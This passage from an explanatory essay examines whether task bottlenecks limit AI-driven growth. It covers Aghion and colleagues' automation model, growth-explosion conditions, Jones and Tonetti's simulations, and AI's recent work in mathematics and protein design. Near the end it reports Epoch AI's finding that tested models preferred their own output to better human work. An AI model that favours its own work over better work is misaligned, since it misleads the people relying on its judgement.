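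In the worked example, ρ is −1 and the ceiling on output is 1/(1 − β)², where β is the share of tasks machines do. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year. People save and invest part of their income, so capital grows at the same rate and output keeps up with the ceiling. Automation raises capital's share of income, but the falling prices of automated goods lower it by the same amount, so the share stays constant. At this pace, machines would do 63% of tasks after a century and more than 99% after five centuries.

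Each industry shrinks as a share of GDP after machines take it over, as farming did. The automated part of the economy as a whole keeps its one-third share only because machines keep taking over more tasks.

Aghion and colleagues chose a pace of automation that would produce 2% growth, so the figure is not a forecast. In their worked example, automating 2% of the remaining tasks a year instead would give growth of about 4%. They showed that growth can remain steady, with capital's share well below 100%, when machines do almost everything.

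### What the result depends on

Automation is the only technical progress in the simulation. Machines take over new tasks but never get better at the ones they already do. Aghion and colleagues admit that this is too extreme, since farmers, for example, went from the plough to the tractor and then to satellite guidance. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, which suggests that the simulation leaves out a large source of progress.

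Including improvements in general technology can change the result completely. In a second simulation, general technology improves by 2% a year, and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share constant. Growth then accelerates for 150 years, until Aghion and colleagues stop the automation. In a third, technology improves by 0.4% a year, and automation alternates between thirty years on and thirty years off. This can produce a high capital share and slow growth, much like the United States in the years before 2017, but the pattern depends on the settings. With an elasticity below one, steady growth with a steady capital share is a special case. In most cases, Aghion and colleagues expect growth, capital's share or both to rise over time.

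If machines take over tasks fast enough, capital's share of income approaches 100% and labour stops limiting growth. Suppose people invest 21% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, again with ρ at −1. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year then leads to 2% growth and a capital share of one third. At 5% a year, growth is about 10% and capital's share is 71%. Above about 8% a year, capital takes nearly all income in the long run, and growth levels off at 16% because people can't build machines any faster at that rate of investment. These investment and depreciation rates are only illustrative, but the example shows that the bottleneck limits growth only if the remaining human tasks are automated slowly.

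### Why one point a year doesn't come from this model

Aghion's forecast doesn't use the Baumol bottleneck argument. In *The Growth and Employment Effects of AI*, an April 2024 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (Aghion 2024), he explained AI's effect on growth with Zeira's simple formula, which his own 2017 paper had found inconsistent with the twentieth century. He then took his figure of one percentage point a year from the historical comparison. He discussed dominant firms as an obstacle to growth, but not Baumol's cost disease.

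The historical comparison includes bottlenecks indirectly, since growth figures from the electricity and computer eras already reflect whatever held back the gains. The task formula that Aghion and Bunel used has no term for bottlenecks, because it doesn't allow a task's share of GDP to shrink as the task becomes cheaper.

This omission hardly matters for a ten-year forecast. In Aghion and Bunel's baseline, AI saves 40% of labour costs in tasks whose labour accounts for about 17% of GDP. If buyers insisted on the same mix of tasks, the most severe bottleneck possible, the cost of producing GDP would fall by 6.8%, as the formula gives. It would fall by 7.6% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, and by 8.4% if it were one, as in Zeira's model. The disputed figures for exposure and cost savings change the forecast far more.

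Bottlenecks matter much more when the savings are large. If AI made all that labour free, output would rise by about 21% with a fixed mix of tasks and by about 46% at an elasticity of 0.5. In Zeira's model, output could rise without limit.

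## Would the bottlenecks hold if AI also did the research?

The bottlenecks would hold as long as people had to do some essential part of both research and production, though research could still speed up enormously. In the 2017 model, growth can accelerate without limit only if machines do all production, all research or, when tasks can more easily substitute for each other, a large enough share of the two combined.

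### How the model produces ideas

Aghion and colleagues treat research as a set of tasks, just as they treat production. New ideas arrive at the rate

*Ȧ = A^φ F(BK, CS)*

A is the stock of ideas, which raises output in proportion, and Ȧ is the amount added each year. K is capital and S is the number of researchers. F combines the research tasks as in the goods model, with an elasticity of substitution below one. B and C depend only on the share of tasks that machines do. As in production, automation raises C and lowers B. The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones, with a positive value meaning they help and a negative value meaning they hinder.

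Capital keeps accumulating, so in the long run researchers are the scarce input and the formula simplifies to A^φ × C × S. If machines take over half of all research tasks and automation then stops, an elasticity of 0.5 implies that C rises from 1 to 4, so ideas at first arrive four times as fast. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2, based on earlier research into how much harder ideas have become to find. At that value, growth gradually returns to its old rate, and the stock of ideas ends up 59% larger than it would have been. A single step of automation raises growth permanently only if φ is at least one.

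Continuing automation does raise long-run growth:

*g_A = (g_C + g_S) / (1 − φ)*

Here g_A is the growth rate of ideas, g_C is the growth rate of C through automation, and g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If machines take over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year and the elasticity is 0.5, C grows by about 2% a year. If the number of researchers also grows by 1% a year and φ is −2, ideas grow by 1% a year, compared with 0.33% without automation.

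By this formula, Aghion's extra 0.4 points a year from ideas would require machines to take over an additional 0.6% of the remaining research tasks each year. That is a modest requirement for AI, but the gain would arrive slowly. If ideas had been growing by 1% a year, growth would be only 0.1 points higher after ten years and 0.2 points higher after 21. A sudden jump in automation would make some of the gain arrive sooner.

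### When growth explodes

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date.

Full automation of production leads to Type I. Output is then A × K and grows at the rate *g + sA − δ*, where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output invested, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If A starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year, 21% of output is invested, and 5% of capital wears out each year, output growth starts at 18% a year and reaches 39% after 35 years.

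Full automation of research leads to a Type II singularity if φ is above zero, because each idea then speeds up the search for the next. In a simplified version where the stock of ideas initially grows by 2% a year, output becomes infinite after 100 years if φ is 0.5 and after 500 years if it is 0.1. If φ is below zero, growth slows instead.

With an elasticity of one, an explosion doesn't require complete automation. It happens if

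*γ = σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1*

where α is the share of production tasks that machines do, β is their share of research tasks and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. If σ is 1 and machines do the same share of both kinds of task, the thresholds are as follows.

| φ | Growth explodes if machines do more than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% of tasks |
| 0 | 50% |
| −2 | 75% |

The last step of the published proof of this condition is wrong. When α, β and φ are all 0.5 and σ is 1, it requires A^(−0.5) to be larger than A, which is false once A exceeds 1. In his annotated copy of the paper by Aghion and colleagues, Charles Jones marks the step as wrong and credits economist Philip Trammell with a correct proof, so the result still holds.

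Trammell thinks the paper understates its result. In a 2023 review of Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, he points out that fully automating both production and research always leads to a Type II explosion, however hard ideas become to find. This is because, in the formula, γ grows without limit as α approaches one, whatever the value of φ. Trammell accepts that infinite output is physically impossible, but he uses such results as a guide to the conditions in which growth should accelerate.

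### The four obstacles

Aghion and colleagues give four reasons why an explosion might not happen. The first is that some essential tasks may resist automation. If the elasticity is below one, even a small share of human tasks in both research and production is enough to prevent an explosion.

The second is that ideas may keep getting harder to find. This is partly because human researchers have more to learn than they used to and specialise more narrowly. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, cites a study in which papers had less impact the further researchers moved from their earlier work, and the penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s. A model trained on most of what people have written may avoid this problem, but if the easy discoveries are running out, AI will also find new ones harder to make.

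Physical limits are the third obstacle. Computers became about 10^11 times faster between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth didn't accelerate. Power stations improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics cap their efficiency. If energy is essential, faster computing can't make up for these limits. In a similar comparison, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones says that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

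The computing example is good evidence that a huge improvement in one input needn't speed up growth, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Growth might have slowed without computers, especially if ideas were getting harder to find. Computers also mostly followed people's instructions, whereas AI may take over some of the work of deciding what to do.

The fourth obstacle is weaker incentives. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model each innovation as two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. The faster machines complete the first step, the sooner a rival's product replaces the existing one, and the less people can earn from the second step. In the extreme case, the return on human research falls to zero and growth fades. Innovators here are displaced too quickly, whereas in Aghion's argument about dominant firms they have too little chance of displacing a leader. This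 obstacle disappears if machines can also do the second step. Trammell adds that copying other people's innovations could run into bottlenecks of its own.

### How high is the ceiling?

In his talk, Benjamin Jones argues against the objection that the limits may be too high to matter for decades. He cites his own evidence that research tasks combine like a harmonic mean, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In that case, if AI did half of all research tasks instantly and for free, progress would only double.

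But his example assumes that the researchers whose tasks AI takes over don't help with the remaining tasks. Benjamin Jones's fuller model, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), lets a laboratory move its budget between tasks. At the same elasticity, and starting from research done entirely by people, it gives a fourfold gain.

| Research tasks AI does perfectly | Speed-up if researchers can't switch tasks | Speed-up if they can | Eventual stock of ideas if they can and φ is −2 |
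|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.6 times as large |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 4.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 22 times |

The bottleneck is much tighter if extra people can't speed up the remaining work. More staff can run more experiments at once, but they can't make cells grow faster or learn a drug's five-year effects in one year. The last column is also far less dramatic than the previous one because new ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows.

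Jones and Tonetti reply to the objection with a similar calculation for the whole economy. They suppose AI does all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. This estimate holds the output of every other task fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing. If those people doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, GDP would rise by about 48%. If capital also grew in line with output, GDP would reach 2.7 times its old level. Retraining and investment take time, so the lowest figure is the best guide to the first few years and the highest to the long run.

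### What if machines did everything?

If robots could do the physical work as well, people would no longer be the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti list several papers that raise the possibility of explosive growth on these grounds, including Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), Korinek and Suh (2024) and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025).

Jones and Tonetti's reply is mostly about timing. Aghion and colleagues took the pace of automation as given, but in Jones and Tonetti's simulations it depends on research. New ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and this leads to more ideas. If machines keep improving at the average pace for American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is then 13% above its earlier trend. The January version of their paper put that gain at 19%, so the estimate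 may change again.

In a second simulation, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth nears 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential task. This happens even though φ is −2, because machines eventually take over production as well as research, as in Trammell's case.

In the slower simulation, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or leave 3% of tasks to people. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything and falls towards 0.5% a year if they don't. The speed of automation therefore matters much more for a forecast of the next few decades than whether automation is ever complete.

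Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the forecast on this point. The blogger expects automation to come sooner, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wider disagreement largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. But an optimist can accept that weak links constrain growth and still expect machines to replace them quickly.

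### Substitutes and the elasticity

People and firms also look for substitutes for scarce tasks. Once AlphaFold could predict protein shapes, for example, biologists no longer had to work out every shape in the laboratory. If such substitutes are common, the elasticity of substitution is higher than the bottleneck argument assumes.

Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this. In their model, a machine can replace a person at any task once it is cheap enough, and people can invent new ways of doing old tasks. Most of the estimates they use are below one, even though those estimates already reflect such workarounds. AlphaFold fits both the objection and their view, since drug designers still have to find a compound that works and test it in cells, animals and people.

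The weaker part of their case is the value of the elasticity. In his review for The Unjournal, the economist Seth Benzell says the 2017 paper is in effect a call for other researchers to measure it, and that a table of existing estimates would have helped. Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on this value. They calculate a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself, and growth explodes if the measure exceeds one. It is 0.95 in their slower simulation and 2.06 in the faster one. By their approximate formula, raising the elasticity alone from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift the slower figure from about 1.0 to 1.3. An elasticity of 0.5 is well within the range of estimates for capital and labour, although Jones and Tonetti think the figure for individual tasks is lower.

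Any elasticity below one is enough to support the basic argument that essential human tasks limit output, but not to forecast confidently that growth will stay near 2%.

Benzell's main criticism, which points towards slower growth, is that Aghion and colleagues assume people always save the same share of income. In Benzell's own models, young workers save out of their wages and older people spend what they own. Automation shifts income from young workers to older people, so saving and investment can fall, in some cases by enough to leave later generations poorer.

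### What AI has done in research so far

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI getting past a human bottleneck. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, about sixteen times the pace of the best previous year, when four were resolved. Checking can be automated too. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in October, and about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

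This is strong evidence that AI can do research tasks that many people expected to need humans for much longer, but weaker evidence of faster economic growth. Mathematicians can work without laboratories or patients, and their field is a small part of all research. They had also built up a stock of well-defined problems over decades, and AI can solve each one only once. Charles Jones argues that people must still decide which hypotheses to test. In this case, people had chosen the questions. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems.

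The bottleneck is easier to see in biology. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), so a laboratory has to test about nine designs for each success. Binding is only an early step towards a drug.

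Yet AI can ease this bottleneck without doing any laboratory work. If better designs doubled the success rate, the same laboratory would find twice as many working proteins. The 2017 model leaves this out, because its machines either take over a research task or don't affect how well people do it. Other delays have little to do with the quality of the designs. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes the real bottlenecks in biomedical science as physical, institutional and human, such as the 12 to 18 months it takes to get a grant.

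Judgement is still a bottleneck even in research that people do entirely on computers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

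Weaknesses like these matter more in a long project than in a test, where each question is marked separately. If a project has twenty steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish only two projects in three. Epoch AI's results therefore support the bottleneck argument for now, though they cover one organisation's work and could soon be out of date. Better models may remove the need for human judgement within a few years. Laboratory testing will probably remain a bottleneck for longer, because speeding it up also takes robots, equipment and new ways to test treatments.
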